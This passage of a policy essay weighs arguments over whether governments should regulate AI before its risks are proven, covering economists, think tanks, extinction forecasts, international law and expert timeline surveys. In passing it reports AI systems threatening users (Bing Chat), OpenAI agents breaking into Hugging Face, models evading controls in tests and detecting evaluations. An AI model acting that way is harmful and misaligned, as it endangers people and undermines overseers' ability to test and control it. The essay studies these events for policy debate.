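"You must be kidding," Cochrane wrote on X, objecting that policymakers were being asked to act before they had "any idea what they're doing". On the Cato Institute's podcast the following week, he said that economists' standard procedure for justifying regulation is to document a market failure, show how a rule would fix it, and consider how the rule itself might fail. He said the signatories had done none of this. US unemployment stood at 4.1 per cent, and AI had not yet had much effect on the figures for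 jobs or productivity. If it did, he said, "one can react to these things in real time".

That advice suits unemployment fairly well, because governments measure it every month and can pay benefits or retrain workers after it rises. Korinek doubted that waiting would work even there. Societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers, he said, but may have only a few years to adapt to AI, so "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". For a catastrophe, the advice fails unless some smaller harm comes first. The missing market failure is also easier to identify in that case. A developer's mistake could kill people who neither made nor bought the product, and a bankrupt company could not compensate them. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality, and it is one of their oldest grounds for regulation.

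The podcast's host, Ryan Bourne, said that at least two signatories supported requiring developers to convince a regulator that a model was safe before releasing it, much as drug companies must. Cochrane replied that a chatbot is a means of communication, and that governments given advance control over communication censor it. He predicted that the regulator's first test would be to ask the model who really won the 2020 election. This is a serious objection to an open-ended power of approval, but a weaker one to a test limited to questions such as whether a model can break into computer networks, although officials could try to widen such a test later.

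Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate who signed the statement, answered Cochrane's side. He argued on X that the industry's pursuit of human-level AI is "in all but name, an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work", so steering the technology must be a first priority. In effect, he was saying that leaving the technology alone is not neutral, because companies are already steering it. But he did not explain how a government would know which inventions will complement workers.

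The economics writer Noah Smith (2026) pressed this point in *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*. He noted that James Watt could not have predicted most uses of steam power in 1765, and that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, wrongly forecast the end of human radiologists, whose hiring and pay then boomed. Smith was content to wait before acting on jobs because so little harm had appeared, but he also wrote that AI presents "a very severe security threat, and we must act on that".

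Basharzad (2026), in *We Need to Do Nothing About AI*, written for the Foundation for Economic Education, made no such exception and argued for inaction until there is "clear evidence of widespread economic harm". Someone would still have to collect that evidence, and Cochrane had doubts about that too. He saw no market failure holding back research on AI's effects, and thought economists were bad at studying entirely new technologies. But he objected mostly to forecasts, so the case for measuring what has already happened still stands.

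### Freedom to innovate by default

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues less from history than from a presumption he calls "permissionless innovation". R Street's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises this as the view that people should be free to experiment unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that targeted laws should deal with specific abuses.

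Thierer thinks existing law would still govern AI under this approach. He pointed out on the Technology Liberation Front blog that federal agencies already apply consumer-protection and civil-rights law to algorithms and that courts are adapting the common law case by case. He accepted that further rules may be needed later to fill gaps. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law-review article, takes the preference for courts further. It offers "a defense of doing less", arguing that judges develop general principles from actual disputes while early statutes rest on unreliable forecasts. Courts are well placed to handle a biased hiring program or a defective car. But they normally need an injured plaintiff and a solvent defendant, so case law offers little protection against a disaster nobody has yet suffered.

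The most important words in Thierer's version are "concrete, near-term threat." Unlike Basharzad's standard, this one could be met before anyone is hurt, for instance by a test showing that a model can plan an attack. But the developer may be the only one with that result, and a presumption that evidence can overturn works badly if those who have the evidence have no duty to disclose it.

His advice to Congress is in tension with this. In testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Thierer (2025) told a House subcommittee that Congress needed to act promptly. According to R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review*, he wanted a national framework that would override state regulation of frontier AI laboratories and their models, and a standing working group led by two federal bodies that work on AI standards. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes how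 California, New York and Illinois have since built their frontier laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Overriding those laws without a federal substitute would remove information that Thierer's exception depends on.

Thierer has a better argument against conflicting state laws than against the duties they impose. Repeated paperwork favours large companies, as he told the subcommittee, but a single national reporting duty would address that complaint, particularly if it applied only to developers of the most powerful models. Some of his allies seem open to such a compromise. Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute after the November 2026 elections, argued in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the threat of a presidential veto gave Congress an opening for light-touch regulation that addresses core concerns.

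Thierer's presumption counts most clearly against a ban. In September 2026, he and Nicholas Thielman attacked the Sanders-Casar bill to ban superintelligence as a plan for comprehensive government control of AI and advanced computation, in R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). But the government can still intervene when there are no general rules. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026) records a post from that June, after the takedown of an Anthropic model, in which Thierer and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute criticised an "escalation of government intervention". A company facing improvised orders might prefer a narrow statute.

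### Why extinction probabilities may be no guide

Thierer asks for a concrete threat, and people who fear AI often reply with a probability. A 10 per cent chance of extinction within a few decades would put AI among any government's first priorities. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, then a doctoral student there, asked what could justify such a number in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argued that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic, and that all three fail for extinction from AI.

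Inductive estimates come from past cases. An insurer predicts a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Choosing the class is always partly a judgement, and it gets harder as events become more unusual. Greece leaving the euro would have been a first, but a forecaster could still compare it with other failed negotiations or forced currency changes. For AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that none of these shows whether superintelligent AI is possible or whether people would lose control of it.

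Deductive estimates come from a model of how the event would happen. Such estimates can be good for asteroid impacts because astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear tests help establish how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Forecasters have no comparable physics for AI. Some assume that human-level AI needs about as much computation as a brain, then guess how much a brain performs. Even if both guesses were right, forecasters still wouldn't know from them whether people could control the AI.

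That leaves subjective estimates, which are a forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor took their evidence from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median "superforecaster", someone with a record of accurate predictions, put it at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the experts said 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. Their written explanations contained speculation that anyone might offer and hardly any quantitative models.

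A forecaster's record doesn't settle whether to trust them about AI risk. Success at predicting elections doesn't carry over to an unprecedented event, and a record cannot be used to tell whether someone exaggerates very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagined two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything, except that one never gives a probability below 1 per cent. Under a standard logarithmic scoring rule, each would have to make about 100 million forecasts for us to be 95 per cent sure that the better one would score higher. They assumed that the two answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, similar arithmetic gives roughly 100,000 forecasts each, still far more than anyone has on record.

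Averaging forecasts doesn't remove a bias that the forecasters share. Narayanan and Kapoor suspected there is one, because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the field or take up forecasting it. They acknowledged reasons why forecasters might instead guess too low, but set them aside because, in their view, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom.

These arguments make a strong case against basing a law on a numerical estimate of risk. A government should not ban a technology because someone multiplied an estimated risk of 10 per cent by eight billion lives. But the arguments do not show that the risk is small, and a rule could still be justified on other grounds, such as a test in which a model evaded its controls. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader of the essay objected that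 uncertainty "cuts both ways" and asked why the policies should not also have to help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor also asserted that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger, which is itself a forecast without a reference class.

Their position rests on statistics and on the political principle that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This principle is a strong objection to banning open models, but a very weak one to requiring a company to report that its system has broken into someone else's.

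### Resilience in place of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments instead build resilience, the capacity of a system to absorb a shock and keep working. Resilience includes steps taken before a harm occurs, such as early-warning systems, that limit the damage. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but were adopted slowly.

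Their list includes a good deal of regulation: transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, mandatory reporting of adverse events, whistleblower protections, and legal protection for outside researchers. They want policymakers to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself, because nobody knows much about how criminals use AI and the existing incident database depends on what journalists cover.

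They oppose licences for powerful models and bans on releasing model weights, the numbers that let anyone run a model. They argue that enforcement would have to become steadily harsher, because the knowledge needed to build such models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. In their view, restriction would also leave the world dependent on a few models and a single line of defence, with nobody prepared if the weights leaked.

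In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson challenged Kapoor and Narayanan in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. Thompson accepted their view of jobs but thought that "extraordinary" regulation was justified to keep dangerous products off the market, because AI's abilities surprise even its developers. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They called an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts activity because of anticipated harm, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. Each of these features means that a measure needs a stronger justification, though none makes it wrong.

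Their main evidence came from computer security. Automated tools have been better than people at finding software flaws for years, and anyone can download them, including attackers. But defenders used them too, with better access to their own systems, and software became safer after a rough transition in which teenagers brought down major websites. For biological weapons, they proposed blocking attackers at later steps, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would help whether or not the attacker had used AI.

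In these examples of misuse, one party makes the tool and another uses it to do harm, but OpenAI's own agents carried out the Hugging Face break-in. A rule about how a developer contains its models would be less extraordinary by Kapoor and Narayanan's standard than a restriction on what companies may release, because it would burden the party responsible.

Their argument depends partly on how near advanced AI is. They also recommend promoting competition, partly through open releases, but concede that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. Someone who expects superintelligent AI within a few years has reason to reject the recommendation to promote competition and keep the rest.

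The two sides come closest on testing before release. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most, so holding back a model gains only a little time. But they agree that good evaluation before deployment could give defenders that time to fix their systems. They list transparency, auditing and protection for safety research as things both sides already support, and note that the federal government has not yet taken concrete action on them.

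### Watching closely and reacting fast

*Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (prof serious, 2026), by a chartered engineer writing under that name, accepts rules against failures that have a credible technical basis but opposes rules that depend on conjecture. Its most distinctive argument is that a government may restrict a technology because of uncertainty, prevent the experiments that would have reduced that uncertainty, and so keep the restriction in place. Rules can also shape technical infrastructure in ways that outlast the rules themselves.

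The essay proposes an observatory with the expertise and data to see how people are using AI. Companies would report incidents and near misses to it, and people affected could raise problems directly. The observatory would pass its findings to bodies that can order changes to a system or restrict a particular use. Evidence from testing and near misses should permit action before anyone is harmed, which is a lower threshold than Basharzad's or Cochrane's.

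Andrew McAfee, who has written about technology and work with Brynjolfsson for 15 years, reached a similar view when he declined to sign his colleague's letter. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, McAfee (2026) objected to what he called upstream governance, or building guardrails before anyone knows the effects. In his rewrite of the letter's last sentence, he asked for "the capabilities needed to respond quickly and effectively" to whatever challenges AI brings.

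Two readers doubted that such capabilities would appear. One thought the weaker assumption might be that institutions could catch a system moving faster than they can legislate. The other noted that Congress had still not dealt with social media's harm to children after more than a decade.

Their doubts apply to a government that monitors first and seeks its powers later. An observatory would need a legal right to companies' data, and an agency could halt a dangerous use within days only if a statute already gave it the authority. Both rules would have to be in place before harm is shown, but they would leave open what the agency will eventually forbid, which McAfee and the engineer say nobody can yet know.

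## Why critics say distant risks can justify rules now

Most critics of waiting argue that a government can have good reason to prepare for a danger even if nobody knows when it will arrive, so they do not need to prove that advanced AI is close. Some add that demanding proof before acting makes the proof harder to get.

### Distance and urgency

Stuart Russell responded to Ng's remark about Mars by comparing AI risk to an asteroid. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), he wrote that if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. Governments would begin an emergency project at once, because they could not tell how long a solution would take. The right time to start depends on both when the harm will come and how long it takes to prepare.

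Russell thought Mars was a poor comparison because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, while companies are spending enormous sums on making AI more capable. He suggested that a closer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe when they arrived.

Russell's asteroid comparison makes his case look easier than it is. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit, so they would know the date of impact and roughly what a rescue had to achieve. Nobody has observed superintelligence in this way, and how much to spend preparing for it must depend partly on how likely it is. The emergency project Russell describes is also a research effort. In his article, he asked AI researchers to abandon what he calls the standard model, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective people give it, but he didn't ask for legislation. Someone could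 accept the whole comparison and conclude, as Castro now does, that governments should pay for safety research.

Russell had argued along the same lines in 2016, when he and Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, replied to Etzioni in MIT Technology Review. Etzioni had claimed in his headline that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that he had asked the experts only about timing, not about whether it was a threat. Nick Bostrom had asked about the threat in the surveys Etzioni was criticising, and more than half of the leading researchers who responded saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

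Etzioni's and Bostrom's surveys barely differed on timing. More than half of Bostrom's respondents also expected to wait over 25 years for a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI. FHI, Bostrom's own institute, where Dafoe was a research associate, reported that a more detailed comparison by Dafoe and Russell found the results similar. Dafoe and Russell wrote that Etzioni could just as well have announced that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

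That headline would have overreached too, because "more than 25 years" was the natural choice for anyone who thought superintelligence possible but far from certain. Bostrom's figure also has a weakness, since it combines people who feared a disappointing outcome with people who feared extinction. But Dafoe and Russell were right that Etzioni could not get from "more than 25 years away" to "not a threat". By that logic, they wrote, governments should also ignore climate change. In his published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting a researcher who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and defended his data as unique. He did not address the climate comparison, though he might have replied that scientists could already measure the warming and use physics to project it.

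Dafoe and Russell also noted that Lord Rutherford, perhaps the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within 24 hours. A sceptic can counter with Herbert Simon's chess forecast, which was thirty years too early. Experts evidently underestimate progress as well as overestimate it, which is a problem for any policy that relies on a long wait.

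### Time to prepare

Human-level AI may also be the wrong threshold for regulation. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) says that systems able to hack computers or create biological weapons would be dangerous "even if they couldn't iron a shirt". It compares waiting to act until AI causes harm with waiting to respond to COVID-19 until scientists fully understood it.

Laws take years to write. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024 (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*). OpenAI released ChatGPT between those dates, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models that the first draft lacked. If a country needs a rule in ten years, and drafting it, setting standards and hiring inspectors will take six, it has to start within four years.

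Cochrane could also cite this episode, because the Commission's first draft missed the systems that soon mattered most. But legislators already had a bill in progress and could amend it, which was quicker than starting a new one.

The evidence also lags behind AI development. An international team led by Yoshua Bengio published its first *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025, then found that it could not wait a year to revise it. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the field was moving too fast for a single annual report.

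The best answer to the argument from lead time is that some preparation cannot start early. Researchers may need capable systems to learn how to control them, and Castro expects such systems to help find their own weaknesses. This is plausible for technical safeguards, but much less so for passing a statute or giving an agency the right to inspect a laboratory, neither of which has to wait for a better model.

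Early work on distant risks may also be useful now. According to *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), many technical problems matter for both present and future systems, so there is no need to choose between them. The Obama White House had reasoned similarly, though this overlap is a better argument for research than for rules aimed only at catastrophe.

### What the demand for proof leaves out

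In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to include a way to shut a model down and to assess, before releasing it, whether it could cause mass casualties or other critical harm. Newsom wrote that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had already objected that there was little scientific evidence of such harms.

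In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, the computer scientists Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) used the veto as an example of a wider movement. They have nothing against evidence, but they argue that a high standard of proof favours some conclusions over others because of how evidence about AI is produced.

Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. A tester can quickly find out whether a chatbot insults an ethnic group, but has more trouble finding subtler prejudices in the words it associates with that group. Much of the research comes from the companies that regulation would affect, or from academics who have taken their money or worked for them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026),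 a study of the public comments that US agencies receive, cites earlier work on "information capture", in which an industry gains control over decisions through the volume and complexity of what it tells regulators.

Casper and his co-authors add that a system can look safe until it fails. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that record helped people neglect safety warnings. But this example supports a narrower lesson than the one they draw, because engineers had seen damage to the shuttle's seals on earlier flights and managers disregarded that evidence.

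Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil-fuel interests in the 1980s called for more research to delay regulation, and Casper and colleagues found the same pattern in disputes over acid rain and the ozone layer. In their paper, they printed three unattributed statements that the evidence was too weak for action, and invited readers to guess the source of each. One came from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, another from a 1990 paper by the climate sceptic Fred Singer, and the third from the 2024 letter by Lofgren and her colleagues.

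This rhetorical device is clever but proves little, because people who think the evidence is thin will say so in similar words whether they are right or wrong. Casper and his co-authors make a stronger point about conflicts of interest. They noted that five of the seventeen people who wrote a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy had ties to companies that the article did not list.

A better reply to the tobacco comparison is that it assumes a harm insiders already know about. By 1965 cigarettes had been killing people for decades, and the US Surgeon General had said so the year before. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run the company's campaign of denial, knew a good deal about that harm. He later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". No AI company is known to have a secret study showing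 that its models will end humanity, and some of the industry's leading figures, unlike tobacco executives, say publicly that their products might be that dangerous.

So the precedent fails for extinction, though it works better for facts that only the developer has, such as what a model did in testing or how it came to threaten its users. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, draws a similar lesson from tobacco, where the suppression of independent research left consumers with less choice, undermined stronger state policies and ended in expensive litigation. The report also counts simulations, adversarial testing and historical experience as evidence, alongside harms already observed, so a government using that definition could act on evidence before anybody was hurt.

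### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and his co-authors distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They write that limited understanding can be a legitimate argument for postponing a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one. They think it is a reason not to postpone process rules, because a government comes to understand the technology through them.

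They list fifteen goals for a first round of regulation. Developers would register their most advanced systems, assess the risks and let an independent party do the same, document their security and shutdown procedures, and report serious incidents. Whistleblowers would get legal protection. None of the goals requires a view about which risk matters most or when it will arrive. By their count, as of February 2025 the European Union had at least partly adopted all but one, while the United States had fully adopted only one, a government institute to study AI.

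Documentation needs to be mandatory because companies otherwise have a legal reason not to write risks down. Casper and his co-authors quote legal advice warning companies about the engineer who spots a possible design flaw and emails a supervisor. If somebody later sues, the email may help prove that the company knew about the flaw. If every firm has to document its risks, and courts can compare one firm's precautions with another's, a company gains more from being careful than from knowing nothing.

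The critics answer two objections. Developers may find the duties burdensome, but the largest have already promised to carry out the most demanding ones. If the information leads to stricter laws later, that will be because it persuaded legislators, as evidence should. But the critics are too quick to call the cost of making a company register a system by mistake "practically negligible." Filling in a form takes little effort, but an independent assessment takes skilled people and time.

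Even so, the proposal narrows the disagreement, because Narayanan and Kapoor, whom Casper and his co-authors criticise, also want mandatory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". It says a government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

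They gave several reasons why the evidence lags. Developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves. Pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and models have become more likely to detect when somebody is testing them. Researchers have robust data on AI-generated media and weaknesses in computer security, but they rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory to assess risks from future capabilities.

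The dilemma does not favour either side, but it does mean that waiting is not the cautious choice by default. Whether acting early or waiting does more harm depends on the rule and on how easily a government could reverse it. The report makes no policy recommendations. Kapoor and Casper helped to write it, and Russell and Narayanan were among its senior advisers.

### The argument from international law

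Atkinson offered his innovation principle as an alternative to the precautionary principle. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, who teach law at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, think governments are not free to choose between the two, because the precautionary principle already obliges them to act on AI.

In the Rio Declaration of 1992, states agreed that where environmental damage might be serious or irreversible, "lack of full scientific certainty" was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Treaties and courts have since applied the idea to chemicals, biotechnology and public health, so Druzin and colleagues treat it as a general principle of international law. They argue that although scientists disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction, extinction would be irreversible, so uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing. They compare this position with that of small island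 states in the climate negotiations of 1991, when Vanuatu's ambassador said of conclusive proof, "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

Critics base a duty to regulate on the right to life. Human rights treaties bind states and not companies, but a state must also protect people from threats that private companies create. The UN Human Rights Committee holds that this duty covers "reasonably foreseeable threats". In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* it considered a rise in sea level ten to fifteen years ahead, so a danger evidently need not be imminent for the committee to consider it. But the committee found breaches of other rights, not of the right to life, and thought that ten to fifteen years still left Australia time to protect the islanders who brought the case. A government that expects advanced AI in fifteen years could cite the decision to defend not regulating yet.

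Druzin and his co-authors acknowledge other rulings that help their case even less. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general international law. Druzin's team also wants developers to have to prove a product safe before selling it, but in a 2010 dispute over pulp mills the International Court of Justice declined to interpret a precautionary approach as shifting the burden of proof in this way.

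A weaker version of their argument, that governments may regulate but don't have to, has better support. In a 2001 case about asbestos, the WTO's appeal judges accepted that a government protecting health may rely on a respected minority of scientists. A country with strict AI rules could cite that ruling to answer a trade complaint. Even if governments did have a duty of care, it would leave open what they must do. Paying for testing and watching the laboratories closely might be enough.

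Defenders of waiting object to the principle itself because precaution can also cause harm. If a rule delays a program that detects tumours, some patients who would have lived will die, though nobody can identify them. McGinnis asks why the benefits that regulation prevents should count for less than the harms it might avert. Opponents of the principle often cite *Laws of Fear*, in which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that strict precaution forbids every course of action, including inaction, since all of them carry some risk. Druzin and his co-authors reply that Sunstein made an exception for catastrophic risks whose probability nobody can state. For these he proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" and a large margin of safety, while still asking governments to choose the least costly measure that works.

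Russell instead replies that an accident can destroy the benefits too. Between 1991 and 2010 the nuclear industry added about a tenth as much capacity a year as it had just before the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Opponents of early rules can also cite this history, because countries that built fewer reactors often burned more coal, and coal smoke kills people every year. But if the public overreacts to disasters, people who care most about AI's benefits have their own reason to want modest safety rules before one happens.

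### The word "Luddite"

When ITIF gave its Luddite Award to people who had warned about AI, some readers objected more to the prize than to the opinion behind it. *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, first published in ACM Ubiquity in February 2016, called the label dishonest and argued that anyone who thinks such people are mistaken should "point out their errors" instead of smearing them. Supporters of the treaties that limit nuclear weapons and ozone-destroying chemicals also opposed particular technologies, and few people would call them Luddites. Even the original Luddites broke the machines that threatened their jobs and did not oppose all machinery.

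The post compares the award with the Golden Fleece Awards, which Senator William Proxmire gave out from 1975 to 1988 for supposed waste of public money. Many of those went to government-supported research, and Ed Catmull, a co-founder of Pixar, thought they made researchers afraid to take risks. The institute exists to promote innovation, but it had adopted a method that critics said discouraged it.

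The author conceded that some alarms are baseless, including those about vaccines and genetically modified crops, and shared ITIF's impatience with exaggerated fear. But he also remarked that Atkinson had made no substantive contribution to science, which is no more an argument than calling someone a Luddite. The charge also fits the award better than it fits Atkinson, who explained his reasons at length four months later.

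There is a serious argument behind the insult "Luddite", which is that people have predicted disaster many times and have usually been wrong. As Etzioni put it in a passage Russell quotes, "At the rise of every technology innovation, people have been scared." Russell answered that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, two founders of the field, had worried about intelligent machines, and that nobody calls nuclear engineers Luddites for wanting to control a reactor. His answer addresses the charge of ignorance but not the record of failed predictions, which is a fair reason to demand an explanation of why AI is different.

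The record of past warnings is harder to judge than it looks, though, because a warning that works prevents the disaster and can later look like a false alarm. Scientists predicted damage to the ozone layer before anyone had detected it, and the prediction led others to look for the damage and governments to ban the chemicals responsible. The record also cannot include a correct forecast of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

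Critics can also attack sceptics' motives. In *October Newsletter* (2018), Seth Baum, who directs a think tank called the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, announced two papers on superintelligence, one of them about scepticism as a political tool. He distinguished scepticism meant to improve understanding from scepticism with other aims, such as protecting profits, and used the tobacco industry as his model of the second kind. He thought AI companies had the money to copy it and employed many of the experts best placed to judge the danger.

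Most of the debate so far seemed honest to Baum, who found no sceptical campaign on the scale of the tobacco industry's. The clearest hints of political motives came from academics, who remembered that earlier hype about AI had ended in cuts to their funding and wanted to avoid a repeat. Baum took no position on whether the sceptics were right. He also noted that a company might express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and avoid regulation. Since either opinion can serve somebody's interests, a motive is a reason to check an argument more carefully, but the argument may still be sound.

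## How near the risks are: forecasts and events

The arguments for preparing early hold even if advanced AI is a long way off, but a government that expects it in five years will want different rules from one that expects it in fifty, and will want them sooner. Sceptics have given dates since 2015, so some of their statements can be checked as of December 2026.

### Surveys of researchers, 2012 to 2023

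In 2012 and 2013, Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller asked four groups of experts for the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were 2040 to 2050 for a 50 per cent chance and 2075 for a 90 per cent chance (Müller and Bostrom 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*).

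The computer scientist Toby Walsh thought their sample was skewed towards early dates. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), he pointed out that only 29 of the 170 respondents came from a list of the hundred most-cited authors in AI. The largest group, 72 people, had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, and people who specialise in it probably expect it sooner than their colleagues do. Walsh surveyed a larger group of AI and robotics experts alongside members of the public. The experts typically gave dates decades later than the public did, which suggests that they were not exaggerating their own field's prospects.

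For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Katja Grace and four colleagues surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. They asked some respondents when unaided machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when it would be possible to build machines that did every occupation better and more cheaply. The two sets of answers were 77 years apart, although they should have been close because an occupation is a bundle of tasks.

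Another team surveyed researchers in late 2019, including some of Grace's original respondents. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that the returning group's date for an even chance had moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. Grace repeated her survey in 2022, with 738 replies, and in 2023, with 2,778. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the later results.

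| Survey | What machines must be able to do | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| 2016 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 2138 |
| 2019 | Every or almost every task people do now | 2060 |
| 2022 | Every task, as in 2016 | 2060 |
| 2022 | Every occupation, as in 2016 | 2164 |
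| 2023 | Every task, as in 2016 | 2047 |
| 2023 | Every occupation, as in 2016 | 2116 |

The forecasts in this table include both a few decades and a century. The dates for "every task" barely changed for six years, then moved thirteen years earlier in a single year, just after the release of ChatGPT. Forecasts that can change so much in a year are an equally poor basis for a policy of waiting and for announcing a deadline.

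### The panel of spring 2026

The institute that ran the extinction tournament Narayanan and Kapoor criticised also keeps a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the answers it collected between 20 April and 11 May. The milestone was a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

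- in every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks;
- running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Panellists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that such a system existed. They then estimated when this would happen, assuming it did. The median expert put the chance at 80 per cent and the year at 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also put the chance at 80 per cent, but the year at 2047.

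Multiplying by the 80 per cent gives roughly a 40 per cent chance of the milestone by 2050 and a 20 per cent chance by 2039, so the median expert does not think it more likely than not by 2050. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. A sceptic can reasonably say that most of the probability lies decades away, but a 20 per cent chance within thirteen years is a lot for something that Atkinson put nearer to a century off.

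The definition leaves out physical work, which makes the milestone easier to reach than the one in Grace's surveys, but it is still hard to reach because a system must perform at the 90th percentile in every occupation covered. A system that outdid all the world's programmers and mathematicians would still fail if it were only an average negotiator. Such a system could nevertheless be very dangerous, since breaking into computer networks requires far fewer skills than the full range of office work. Even if the forecast of 2050 is correct, a government could not use it to determine when catastrophic risk begins.

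The panel's shorter-term forecasts are easier to check. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, rates them by how long a human expert would need to do the software tasks they can complete. When the survey opened, the best model could manage tasks of one and a half hours with 80 per cent success. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Progress that the forecasters expected to take eight months was nearly complete in under three weeks. This doesn't prove that their date of 2050 is too late, because software tasks are only part of office work, but it does show that people who follow the field closely can underestimate how fast it is moving.

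The public expected even slower progress, with a median date of 2037 for eight-hour tasks, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. In Walsh's survey a decade earlier, on a different question, the experts were the more cautious group.

### The old statements beside the new results

In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of the company's AI model, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproved for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model had helped to solve hundreds of other mathematical problems, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. The researchers Grace surveyed in 2016 had expected machines to take a little over forty years to routinely prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals, choosing the theorems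 themselves. Apart from the choice of theorem, which people made, this happened decades earlier than they forecast.

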